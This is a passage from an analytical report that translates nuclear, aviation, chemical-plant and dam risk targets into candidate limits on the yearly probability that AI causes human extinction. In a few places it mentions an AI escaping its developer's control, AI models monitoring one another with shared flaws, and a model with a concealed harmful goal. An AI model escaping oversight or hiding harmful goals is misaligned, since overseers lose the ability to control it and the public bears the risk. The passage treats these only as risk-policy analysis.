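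**Core damage.** The event reading of the core damage target is the most lenient American result and the hardest to defend, because core damage seldom kills anybody outside the plant. NRC staff chose $10^{-5}$ for large early releases because existing risk studies suggested that it would keep plants within the objective for accidental death. If a plant meets all three figures exactly, they fit together like this (the last factor on the left was calculated here):

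$$10^{-4} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{20} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

The NRC accepts core damage at a frequency of $10^{-4}$ per year because it expects only about 1 accident in 200 to kill the average person within a mile of the plant. One accident in ten leads to a large early release, and one such release in twenty kills that person. An event that kills everyone would make both fractions 1, so its frequency would have to fall to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per year to keep that person equally safe.

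Society can also recover from core damage. The world has roughly 400 power reactors, and if each just met the target, there would be a core damage accident about every 25 years (calculated here). Engineers learn from each accident and change the other plants, but nobody would be left to do that after an extinction.

The core damage target might still be useful for AI as a limit on some earlier event, such as a powerful system escaping its developer's control. If at most 1 escape in 200 ended in extinction, a limit of $10^{-4}$ a year on escapes would keep extinction below $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The difficulty is the fraction. Reactor engineers can study a containment building and estimate how often it would fail, but for AI there is no agreed way to estimate how many escapes would end in disaster. (The computer scientist Stuart Russell also starts from a meltdown figure in his proposal for AI.)

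Read literally, the British 100-death target covers extinction, since an event that kills 8 billion people kills "100 or more". The limit on the probability of extinction is therefore $10^{-5}$ a year. This is stricter than the British limit on individual risk, so it would be the binding limit for an AI developer who had to meet both.

But like any event reading, this one does not account for the number of deaths. If the target is scaled by deaths instead, the limit drops by a factor of 80 million, to $1.25 \times 10^{-13}$, assuming each accident in the category kills exactly 100 people. If a typical accident killed 10,000, mostly through cancer years later, the target would allow 0.1 expected deaths a year and the scaled limit would be $1.25 \times 10^{-11}$ (calculated here). Setting how quickly the permitted frequency should fall above the threshold requires an F-N line, because a single-threshold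 target does not specify it.

**Expected deaths near an American plant.** The expected-deaths reading is weaker here than it was for EPA's rules, because the NRC's objectives don't specify a number of people. If nobody lives within a mile of a plant, the NRC assumes for the calculation that one person lives a mile away and holds the plant to the same objective. The expected number of deaths inside that mile is actually zero, so the expected-deaths reading would allow no risk of extinction. Where people do live nearby, the allowed risk rises with their number, as it did with the carcinogens. With an assumed 100,000 people within ten miles, the cancer objective allows an annual extinction probability of 1 in 40 billion (calculated here).

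The advisory committee's draft of 1980 is a better source for this conversion, because it really did limit totals. Its goal for early deaths was 0.4 per 10 billion kilowatt-hours. Dividing by 8 billion people gives an extinction limit of $5 \times 10^{-11}$ for roughly each reactor-year. The committee also wanted "a small element of risk aversion" for large accidents, with a coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient is applied as a power, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 4,000 deaths, and the limit for extinction becomes

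$$p \le \frac{0.4}{(8 \times 10^{9})^{1.2}} \approx 5 \times 10^{-13}$$

(calculated here). The small element of risk aversion makes the limit 96 times stricter. It was a modest adjustment at the scale of a reactor accident, presumably the only scale the committee considered.

### A thousandth of the natural extinction rate

The NRC derived $5 \times 10^{-7}$ from a ratio, which one can also apply directly to extinction, so that AI may add no more than 0.1% to the risk of extinction that humanity faces anyway. Unlike ICH's comparison with ordinary cancer rates, this uses the background risk of extinction.

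Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) put a bound on the background risk in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They considered only natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, including causes nobody has identified. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant $\mu$, the probability of surviving $T$ years is $e^{-\mu T}$. The genus *Homo* has survived for about 2 million years. One can then ask which rate would have made such a long survival only 10% likely:

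$$e^{-\mu T} = 0.1 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \mu = \frac{\ln 10}{2{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{870{,}000}$$

At any higher rate, our ancestors would have needed more luck than that. A thousandth of this is

$$p \le 0.001 \times \frac{1}{870{,}000} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about 1 in 870 million a year (calculated here). The bound depends on whose survival counts and on how much luck one is prepared to believe in:

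| Survival record | Chance of surviving that long | Bound on the natural rate | 0.1% of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | $7 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The last column was calculated here.

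These bounds are upper limits on the natural rate, not estimates of it. A long record of survival can rule out high rates, but it is compatible with any low one. The genus would have had an 82% chance of lasting 2 million years at a rate of 1 in 10 million a year, and a 99.8% chance at 1 in a billion (calculated here), so its survival is only weak evidence for one rate over the other. If the true natural rate is a hundred times lower than the bound, the AI limit is a hundred times lower as well, so $10^{-9}$ is the most that this derivation could permit. People can also only do this calculation on a planet where their ancestors survived, which might make the past look safer than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues examined this possible bias and judged it unlikely to affect their bounds.

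The result is about 435 times stricter than the individual reading of the same rule. That factor is the ratio between an American's yearly risk of accidental death, 1 in 2,000, and the bound on humanity's yearly risk of natural extinction. The rule limits added risk to a small fraction of the existing risk, so it allows much less added risk of extinction because species die out far less often than people die in accidents.

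A serious objection to using only the natural extinction rate is that the NRC's background risk includes car crashes, fires and falls, most of which involve something people built. A faithful translation would therefore count nuclear war and engineered pandemics in the background risk of extinction. If these came to 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit for AI would rise to $10^{-7}$, about 90 times the figure from natural causes (calculated here). This is a worse form of the earlier problem with percentages, in which AI developers would be allowed to create more risk because others had been reckless. Using only the natural rate avoids this, but it changes the NRC's rule by making it stricter.

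### Goals rather than licensing limits

The NRC does not use these numbers to license plants. In 1990 the Commission decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain for the objectives to serve as licensing standards, although a sample of plants had done better than the objectives required. It judges case by case whether a plant protects the public adequately, and presumes that a plant does if it follows the regulations. It uses the goals to help decide whether the regulations are good enough, and whether an improvement is large enough to impose on existing plants. NRC staff have described the policy as "not a regulation", but said it influenced various regulatory actions.

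Koessler and colleagues recommend much the same for AI. They note that most industries compare an estimate of risk directly with a threshold, while American nuclear regulators use thresholds to work out which safety measures are adequate. For AI, they would use risk thresholds mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger which safeguards, since estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Under this approach, a regulator would ask whether the rules for all developers could plausibly keep the risk below 1 in 2 million a year, and no developer would have to prove that its own system meets that limit.

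For some newer reactor designs, the objectives are closer to a pass-or-fail test. In 2020 the NRC endorsed, with clarifications, an industry method under which the average individual risks from a plant "shall not exceed" $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ a year. In 2026 it issued Part 53, an optional new licensing route for reactors that took effect on April 29, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. For events outside the standard set of design accidents, applicants must use comprehensive risk metrics to demonstrate an appropriate level of safety, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Applicants themselves propose the metrics and performance objectives, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains, and the NRC notes that the objectives are not a "real-time requirement".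 The final rule also changed an earlier proposal on health objectives, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*.

The 1986 policy statement had not changed by August 2025. In 2001 the staff proposed a revision that included the targets for core damage and large early releases, but the Commission rejected it. In July 2026 NRC (2026) proposed what it called its most comprehensive update to reactor licensing in decades, but its list of specific changes did not include the safety goals. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reported that a companion proposal would delete "as low as reasonably achievable" from the radiation protection rules but keep the exposure limits. That change would not affect the derivations above, because they use only the limits. In Britain, ONR's pairs of figures are based on HSE's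 framework, whose principles HSE does not intend to change.

### What else changes between a reactor and an AI system

The NRC compares its objectives with mean estimates of risk, whereas EPA's cancer estimates are deliberately pessimistic. The nuclear figures are therefore easier to use, because an analyst can compare them directly with a mean estimate of the probability of extinction. But when an analyst is very uncertain, her mean estimate can be high even if she thinks there is probably no danger. Suppose she is 99% confident that AI cannot cause extinction and puts the remaining 1% on a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. Her mean estimate is 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 20 times the American objective (calculated here). To meet the objective without changing the 1 in 1,000 figure, she would have to be 99.95% confident that AI cannot cause extinction.

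Extinction is also only one of the ways AI could kill a given person, while the objective for accidental death covers all the accidents a plant might have. In 1985 the advisory committee supported a principle that no single major issue or accident should account for more than about 10% of the risk an objective allows. If extinction counts as a single accident, this principle lowers the individual reading to $5 \times 10^{-8}$, or 1 in 20 million a year (calculated here).

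The goals leave out sabotage and any harm other than to health, both of which matter a good deal for AI. The 1983 version excluded sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring its risk, much as ONR does today. NRC staff acknowledged that Chernobyl showed how badly such an accident can damage a society, and they considered adding a goal for contaminated land, but they recommended against it because the consequences were too hard to predict. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the Commission again chose to keep the existing framework and update its guidance on costs and benefits. A number for the loss of a region would have given some indication of how much to add for the loss of a civilisation, but the goals don't include one.

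The NRC also sets its objectives for each plant. Few people live within a mile of two nuclear sites, so a limit on each plant is nearly a limit on each person's total risk from nuclear plants. But everyone on Earth is exposed to the risk from every AI developer. If 50 developers each imposed a risk of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ a year, each person's total risk would be about 1 in 40,000 a year (calculated here), 50 times what the NRC would accept for someone living beside a single plant.

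## The aviation target for catastrophic failures

Aviation regulators require any failure likely to bring down a passenger aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which they usually take to mean a probability of about 1 in a billion ($10^{-9}$) per hour of flight. This limit looks stricter than it is because it is hourly. If an aircraft flew continuously for a year, the limit would allow each such failure a probability of about 1 in 114,000, and regulators assume that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind.

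### What the rule requires

The American rule requires that a *catastrophic failure condition* be extremely improbable and that no single failure cause one, but it does not give a numerical limit for "extremely improbable". That limit is in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes one acceptable way to comply. (The circular is numbered 25.1309-1B and replaced a 1988 edition.) A failure condition is a faulty state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of failures or errors led to it. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA normally classifies as catastrophic any condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

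A condition is "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to occur during the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. Numerically, this means an average probability per flight hour "on the order of" $10^{-9}$ or less, though the FAA may accept up to three times that. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has nearly the same rule, with the same number, in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*.

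Milder failures are allowed to be more frequent. The limit is about $10^{-5}$ per hour for a "major" condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, and $10^{-7}$ for a "hazardous" one, which could kill a small number of people. Each step up in severity lowers the limit by a factor of 100, but the scale ends at "catastrophic", so an accident that kills two people is in the same class as one that kills 500. If regulators added one more step for extinction, the limit would be $10^{-11}$ per hour, or about 1 in 11 million a year (calculated here). One step seems too few to cover the difference between 500 deaths and 8 billion. The classes also specify too few exact numbers of deaths to draw an F-N line.

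Both regulators insist that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, although FAA allows narrow exceptions. Designers therefore need backups. Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail in the same hour is

$$(10^{-3})^{3} = 10^{-9}$$

If the computers share a fault, the probability that they all fail could be close to 1 in 1,000. The FAA therefore treats several failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

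This rule would be hard for AI developers to meet. A developer who uses one AI model to monitor another would have to show that the two don't share flaws, which is difficult if both were trained on the same data. Two copies of the same model would almost certainly fail. The single-failure rule may be more useful for AI than the numerical target, because an inspector can apply it without estimating the probability of extinction.

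### Where the number comes from

The number goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, the British Civil Aviation Authority in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about 1 per million flight hours, and estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. It concluded that the combined probability of all catastrophic system failures on Concorde should be no more than $10^{-7}$ per hour.

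This total turned out to be impractical to check, because engineers would have had to analyse every system on the aircraft before they knew whether it met the target. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

EASA repeats the derivation in its guidance and calls the assumption of a hundred conditions arbitrary. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values since, reasoning that aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

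*Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the aviation magazine *Vertical*, starts from a different accident rate, about 4 per million hours worldwide in the 1970s. By its account, systems caused about 4 accidents per 10 million hours, and the target of 1 per 10 million was meant as an improvement. That would be a fourfold reduction, whereas in the regulators' account new aircraft only had to be no worse than old ones. Both calculations start from an accident rate that passengers already tolerated. AI has not caused any extinctions, so it has no comparable rate to start from.

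The last step, dividing by a hundred, matters most when applying the target to AI. The British authority wanted to limit the total probability, but it set a share for each failure condition because shares were easier to check. An aircraft with ten catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit, would have a total of $10^{-8}$ per hour. One with a thousand would have $10^{-6}$, ten times what the authority wanted (both calculated here). Anyone who applies $10^{-9}$ to AI has to decide whether extinction is one failure condition or each route to it, such as an engineered pandemic, is a separate one. A limit on the probability of extinction from all routes together corresponds to the total, $10^{-7}$ per hour.

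The verbal definition is far too weak for extinction. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average, and a hundred such conditions would cause an average of nine crashes (calculated here). An engineer can reasonably say she doesn't expect a crash that has a 9% chance of happening in 30 years, but the same wording would also allow a 9% chance of extinction.

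### From flight hours to years

An AI system can run all year, which is 8,760 hours. The event reading of the target for one failure condition is then

$$p \le 10^{-9} \times 8{,}760 \approx 8.8 \times 10^{-6}$$

The individual reading depends on how many hours each person flies, and the expected-deaths reading depends on how many people are aboard. The table assumes that a passenger flies 10 hours a year, a pilot flies 900, and an aircraft carries 150 people, all of whom die in a catastrophic failure. The results are this report's own calculations.

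| What the limit is taken from | Conversion | One failure condition | A hundred failure conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft in the air all year | Event reading | $8.8 \times 10^{-6}$ (1 in 114,000) | $8.8 \times 10^{-4}$ (1 in 1,140) |
| A pilot, 900 hours a year | Individual reading | $9 \times 10^{-7}$ (1 in 1.1 million) | $9 \times 10^{-5}$ (1 in 11,000) |
| A passenger, 10 hours a year | Individual reading | $10^{-8}$ (1 in 100 million) | $10^{-6}$ (1 in a million) |
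| One aircraft in the air all year, 150 aboard | Expected-deaths reading | $1.6 \times 10^{-13}$ (1 in 6 trillion) | $1.6 \times 10^{-11}$ (1 in 61 billion) |

The last row comes from

$$p \le \frac{10^{-9} \times 8{,}760 \times 150}{8 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-13}$$

for one failure condition, and from a hundred times that for all of them.

The limit of 1 in 1,140 is almost nine times as high as the most lenient nuclear result, which comes from core damage. Over 70 years, it would add up to a 6% chance of extinction (calculated here). The limit is so high because it adds up the hourly risk over a whole year, and no passenger spends a whole year on an aircraft. People accept the hourly risk of flying partly because they are exposed to it for only a few hours, whereas everyone would be exposed to an extinction risk from AI all the time.

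The passenger's yearly risk is therefore the better basis for a limit. It is 1 in a million for all failure conditions together, which equals HSE's broadly acceptable level and is twice the NRC's objective for accidental death. This agreement doesn't mean much, because the result assumes that the passenger flies 10 hours a year. The risk would be five times higher for someone who flies 50 hours.

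Passengers also choose to fly and benefit from it. People on the ground, who can die in a crash without having chosen to fly, would be a closer precedent for people who have no say in AI. The *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports 429 deaths in commercial aviation accidents in 2025. Of these, 35 were people on the ground or in other aircraft, including 19 killed when an Air India flight crashed in Ahmedabad. Under the FAA circular, manufacturers should consider risks to ground crew where relevant, but the circular has no separate number for people on the ground.

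### One aircraft or the whole fleet

The table's first and last rows treat a single aircraft as the whole industry. Including the rest requires the total hours flown by the world's airlines. Western-built jets flew 56.5 million hours and made 25.6 million departures in 2014, or about 2.2 hours per flight, according to Boeing figures cited by the Flight Safety Foundation. IATA counts 38.7 million flights in 2025. If those flights had the same average length, airlines flew about 85 million hours that year, equivalent to about 9,700 aircraft flying continuously all year.

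At $10^{-7}$ per hour, the target would allow this fleet between eight and nine catastrophic system failures a year. The event reading then sets no limit at all, since nobody can permit eight extinctions a year, and it would break down in the same way if every running copy of an AI model counted as an aircraft. The expected-deaths reading still works. With 150 people on each aircraft, the target allows about 1,280 deaths a year, and dividing by 8 billion gives a limit on extinction of

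$$p \le \frac{85 \times 10^{6} \times 10^{-7} \times 150}{8 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about 1 in 6 million a year (calculated here). This is nearly 10,000 times as high as the figure for one aircraft. It is also only about six times lower than the passenger's limit.

### One catastrophe in 114,155 plane-years

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* uses the aviation target as an example of a regulator, rather than a company, setting the tolerance for risk. It presents the target as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents and restates it as one catastrophic event per 114,155 plane-years. That figure is a billion hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, so it counts years spent entirely in the air. An aircraft that flew 3,000 hours a year would need about 333,000 calendar years to reach a billion hours (calculated here).

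More seriously, the restatement omits that the target applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with a hundred such conditions could have one catastrophe in 1,142 plane-years and still be within the target. The restatement also turns a design target into an accident frequency, although the FAA warns in the circular that the values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations."

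IATA reports an average of 6 fatal accidents and 34.5 million flights a year for 2021 to 2025, or one fatal accident in almost 6 million flights. At 2.2 hours per flight, the rate is about $8 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, or one fatal accident in roughly 1,400 plane-years of continuous flight (calculated here). Reading 114,155 plane-years as the actual average time between fatal airliner accidents would therefore overstate that time by a factor of about 80.

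### The target and the accident record

By the same figures, fatal accidents from all causes, including bad weather and pilot error, are now slightly rarer per hour than the target allows for system failures alone. If systems still caused a tenth of these accidents, system failures would be about 12 times rarer than the target allows (calculated here). The comparison is rough because IATA's count of fatal accidents includes some that killed only one person, and because the average flight length is for jets in 2014.

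A limit based on what passengers actually bear would therefore be somewhat stricter than one based on the target. IATA's measure of fatality risk, which is roughly a person's chance of dying on a given flight, averaged 0.12 per million flights in 2021 to 2025. A passenger who flies 10 hours a year takes about 4.5 flights, so her yearly risk is

$$4.5 \times 0.12 \times 10^{-6} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{-7}$$

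or about 1 in 1.9 million. At the rate for 2025 alone, which was 0.17, it is about 1 in 1.3 million (both calculated here). A single year is a poor guide, because a few crashes can change it a great deal. The fatality risk was 0.03 in 2023, and two accidents caused more than three-quarters of the deaths on board in 2025.

Fatality risk differs widely between regions. For airlines based in Africa, the average was 1.83 per million flights, about 15 times the world average. Flying the same 10 hours a year with these airlines would carry a risk of about 1 in 120,000 (calculated here). A given type of aircraft has to meet the same design target wherever it flies, so much of the gap probably comes from the age and mix of aircraft and from how airlines fly and maintain them. Someone who wants to base an AI limit on the risk people tolerate in practice would have to decide which region's risk to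 use, and the higher risk in Africa does not show that passengers there are content with it.

### What the target leaves out

Both regulators exclude sabotage from the outside events that an analyst must consider. The FAA also considers it not currently feasible to estimate the probability of crew error. If the warnings are clear and the workload is reasonable, an analyst may assume that the pilots act correctly. Yet EASA notes that crew performance and error have been significant factors in most accidents to large aeroplanes. The target therefore covers only a small part of what makes aircraft crash, as expected given that its derivation allotted systems a tenth of the total.

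A faithful translation to AI would leave out the same things. The limit would not cover terrorists who use an AI system to design a pathogen, or an employee who ignores a warning. The original figure of $10^{-6}$ per hour, one step back in the derivation, includes every cause and gives a passenger a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year (calculated here). But that figure was an estimate of how often aircraft crashed at the time, and the British authority never adopted it as a limit.

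An AI system that pursues a harmful goal because of a fault in its training is harder to classify. In the FAA's terms, it looks most like a *development error*, a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation. Such an error is present in every copy from the start, unlike a pump that wears out at some rate per hour. The FAA offers its probability figures only for hazards that are "statistically controllable". For complex systems, in which engineers cannot test every possible state, manufacturers may use *development assurance*, a planned series of checks on the requirements and design. These checks are more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse. If regulators treated AI the same way, they would judge this extinction risk mainly by how carefully the developer had worked and make little use of the $10^{-9}$ figure.

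The rules on *latent failures*, which stay hidden when they occur, are a closer match. When two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight, EASA requires the manufacturer to show that adding another backup is impractical, that the combined probability of the hidden failures is no more than 1 in 1,000, and that, once a hidden failure is present, the remaining probability of catastrophe is no more than about $10^{-5}$ per hour. An AI developer could similarly assume that a model already has a concealed harmful goal and ask how likely disaster would then be. The aviation limit would be much too high for that purpose, because $10^{-5}$ per hour comes to about 8% a year (calculated here).

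### Learning from crashes

Regulators can work with a figure as small as $10^{-9}$ partly because airlines make tens of millions of similar flights a year and investigators study what goes wrong. According to Boeing data reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than 5 ten years later. The rate calculated here from IATA's recent figures is about 0.17 per million flights, roughly 200 times lower than in 1959. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes much of the long decline to new technology in each generation of aircraft and to continuous small improvements.

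Even this process has gaps, since IATA found that only 63% of the accidents between 2019 and 2023 had led to a published final report. Still, the industry was able to begin with a high accident rate and correct its mistakes over several decades. The FAA also justifies keeping its numbers by pointing to the safety that aircraft have achieved in service. Nobody could justify a limit on extinction that way, because survival is only weak evidence of a low risk, as with the natural extinction rate.

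For new kinds of systems without enough data, the FAA recommends extra caution in the analysis or design, followed by monitoring in service. For AI, extra caution would mean a limit lower than those in the table, though the FAA does not say how much lower. Monitoring could cover only lesser failures, much as aviation investigators learn from nonfatal accidents, of which there were 43 in 2025. How much an AI developer could learn from lesser failures depends on whether the failures that lead to extinction would first appear in a milder form.

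## Lines for accidents with many deaths

Regulators of chemical works and dams distinguish more finely between large accidents than aviation regulators do, and several use F-N lines. Continuing the British line to 8 billion deaths gives a limit on extinction of about 1 in 800 billion a year. The Dutch line is steeper and gives about 1 in 64 sextillion ($6.4 \times 10^{22}$). But regulators drew these lines for accidents that kill tens to thousands of people. Some flatten or stop at the highest death tolls they cover, which can change the limit on extinction by a factor of 80 million.

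### How regulators placed the lines

The British line comes from a decision about Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived around several large industrial installations. After Parliament discussed reports on the danger to them, ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE based a general criterion on this decision: an accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical plant that one company controls on one site, or a cross-country pipeline.

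This is one point on the graph, and HSE gave no slope with it. Its inspectors later assumed a slope of -1, which makes the line

$$F(N) \le \frac{50 \times 1/5{,}000}{N} = \frac{0.01}{N}$$

HSE enforced the line less strictly than its limits on individual risk. Its guidance for inspectors described risks above the line as "uncomfortably high", but when a risk was purely societal, HSE's policy was to ask the company to take cheap measures voluntarily rather than force it to reduce the risk. HSE estimated in the 2000s that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded a similar level, measured by the number of people harmed.

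Hong Kong's government introduced interim guidelines for hazardous sites in 1988 and formally adopted them in 1993, according to *The Environment*, a chapter of its yearbook. They cover places such as gas stores, waterworks that keep chlorine, and explosives depots. The Hong Kong Planning Department limits the risk to any one neighbour to 1 in 100,000 a year and judges societal risk against two F-N lines, with an ALARP region between them. Engineers usually give the upper line as $10^{-3}/N$, so accidents that kill ten or more people are allowed at most once in 10,000 years on average.

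Dam engineers use much the same line. The US Bureau of Reclamation and the US Army Corps of Engineers, which own many of the largest American dams, both use a limit of about $10^{-3}/N$. The Australian National Committee on Large Dams, a professional body, also used this limit in its 2003 guidelines for existing dams.

The Dutch line, usually written as $10^{-3}/N^2$ for each installation, limits group risk, the yearly probability that a group of people die together in an accident with dangerous substances. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, a guide from the Netherlands Institute for Public Safety (NIPV), explains that group risk can be used to measure disruption to society. If disruption grows faster than the number of deaths, that is a reason for a steep line.

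### What a slope implies

Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that a single possible accident carries the same risk at every point on a line with a slope of -1. The British line allows 0.01 expected deaths a year from an accident that kills 10 people, and the same from one that kills 1,000.

The pattern is similar for ranges of death tolls. If a plant's risk follows the British line exactly, accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people cause about 0.023 expected deaths a year, and so do accidents that kill between 100 and 1,000. If it follows the Dutch line, each tenfold range adds a tenth as many expected deaths as the range below it (calculated here).

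The table shows how far the three lines diverge. The figures were calculated here from the formulas above.

| Line | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more | 1,000 or more | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, $0.01/N$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $1.25 \times 10^{-12}$ (1 in 800 billion) |
| Hong Kong and US dams, $10^{-3}/N$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $1.25 \times 10^{-13}$ (1 in 8 trillion) |
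| Dutch, $10^{-3}/N^2$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-9}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-23}$ (1 in 64 sextillion) |

When the British nuclear target for 100 or more deaths is scaled by the number of deaths, it gives the same figure as the second line, because both allow 0.001 expected deaths a year.

The strictest and most lenient lines differ by a factor of 100 for accidents that kill ten people and by a factor of 80 billion for extinction. Almost all of the gap at extinction comes from the difference in the lines' slopes.

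The Dutch figure depends on a strong assumption about how bad extinction is. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the line allows one expected death in a million years. Extending the line to extinction would allow 8 million times fewer expected deaths, which means treating each one as 8 million times as serious as an expected death from the smaller accident. That view is defensible if extinction also destroys everything that later generations would have had, but there is no sign that the Dutch officials who chose the slope considered it.

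An earlier edition of the Hong Kong yearbook chapter, also titled *The Environment*, calls the government's approach "risk aversion" because the acceptable frequency falls as the consequences grow. By that definition, every falling line is risk-averse. Under the textbook definition, a slope of -1 like Hong Kong's is risk-neutral, so any aversion in its rule has to come from how the line ends.

### The Dutch line in current law

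The lowest figure in the table also has the weakest legal standing. According to NIPV, even the old Dutch rules set no hard legal limit on group risk, only an "orienting value" for authorities to consider.

The Dutch Environment and Planning Act, the Omgevingswet, took effect on 1 January 2024 together with the government's *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2024), a decree on environmental quality. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* reports that the law no longer prescribes the earlier form of group risk, which used a calculated F-N curve. Authorities must still take into account the yearly probability that an accident at a site kills ten or more people. They can do this with "attention areas", zones where people indoors may not have enough protection from an accident without extra measures.

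According to the Eerste Kamer's *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), a government note sent to the Dutch senate, attention areas should let local authorities weigh safety openly and early in planning. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (2026), a draft decree, would add further rules on external safety.

A former Dutch guideline would imply an extinction risk below 1 in 64 sextillion if someone continued it far past its intended range, but Dutch law does not require this. The new approach doesn't provide a replacement number. Its attention area for extinction would be the whole planet, and protective measures such as stronger windows or better escape routes would not help.

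### The right-hand edge of the graph

Suppose an AI system has only one possible accident, extinction, with a yearly probability of $p$. Extinction counts as an accident with at least 10 deaths, at least 1,000 and at least a million, so the system's curve on an F-N graph is a horizontal line at height $p$ that extends to 8 billion deaths. To comply, the system must keep this line below the limit at every point, so the lowest part of the limit determines how high $p$ can be. If the limit slopes down, its lowest part is at the far right.

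The Australian dam guidelines of 2003 flatten the line at 100 deaths, so the limit never falls below $10^{-5}$ a year for existing dams or $10^{-6}$ for new ones. The same limits would apply to extinction. At the higher limit, the expected number of deaths from extinction would be 80,000 a year, whereas the sloping part of the same line allows 0.001 (calculated here).

The usual reason for a floor is that engineers can't credibly show that a dam's probability of failure is any lower. This is a reasonable concern, since the British figure of 1 in 800 billion a year means one event in almost 60 times the age of the universe. But such a floor reflects what engineers can demonstrate, not how much risk people are willing to bear. Applying it to AI would permit a 1 in 100,000 risk of extinction every year because of a practical limit on what engineers can show about dams.

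The distinction between existing and new dams is more useful for AI. HSE draws a similar one for housing near chemical plants. In most cases, it advises against new homes where the risk of death would exceed 1 in 100,000 a year, although its tolerable limit for the public is ten times higher. HSE reasons that refusing permission costs little compared with altering something that already exists. The AI systems that people worry about most have not been built yet either, which suggests treating them as new developments. If the same factor of ten applies to the British F-N line, the limit on extinction falls to $1.25 \times 10^{-13}$ (calculated here). However, HSE's reasoning may not apply to AI, because developers would say that refusing a new system is expensive.

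**A vertical cut-off.** Hong Kong's line drops vertically at 1,000 deaths, because the government wants to avoid disasters larger than that. The vertical part stops at a frequency of 1 in a billion years, so a horizontal curve just below that height passes under it. Taken literally, the graph therefore allows an extinction probability of up to $10^{-9}$ a year, whereas a ban on any activity that could kill more than 1,000 people would allow none.

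This is 8,000 times as high as the figure from continuing the sloping line. The two agree at a million deaths, where $10^{-3}/N$ also equals $10^{-9}$. The cut-off is stricter than the sloping line for accidents with between 1,000 and a million deaths, and more lenient above a million. Hong Kong's planners had no reason to consider accidents that large, because a gas store can't kill a million people. Someone who wants to satisfy both parts of the rule could apply the stricter one, which gives $1.25 \times 10^{-13}$ again.

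An outright ban would fit the stated purpose of the cut-off better, but nobody could comply with it because nobody can prove that a probability is exactly zero. The planners presumably regarded one in a billion years as close enough to zero.

HSE expresses an equivalent idea in words, saying it believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". Extinction would seem to qualify if any risk does. But HSE doesn't give a number of deaths at which this principle applies, and its examples of bans involve nothing close to extinction. They include a potent carcinogen that manufacturers could not handle safely, raw lead in pottery glazes, and the employment of young people in lead smelting.

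For dam failures that could kill more than about 1,000 people, the US Army Corps of Engineers calls for an official review of the benefits and risks rather than relying on the line alone. This approach gives no tolerable probability of extinction, so the reviewers of an AI system would need some other basis for their decision. It may still be the best precedent among the four, because it allows for the possibility that a rule for ordinary dams does not suit an exceptional one.

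The table compares the results, all calculated for this report. The rules use roughly the same sloping line, except that the Australian line for new dams is ten times lower.

| What happens at large numbers of deaths | Rule | Highest yearly probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The line flattens | Australian guideline, existing dams | $10^{-5}$ (1 in 100,000) |
| The line flattens | Australian guideline, new dams | $10^{-6}$ (1 in a million) |
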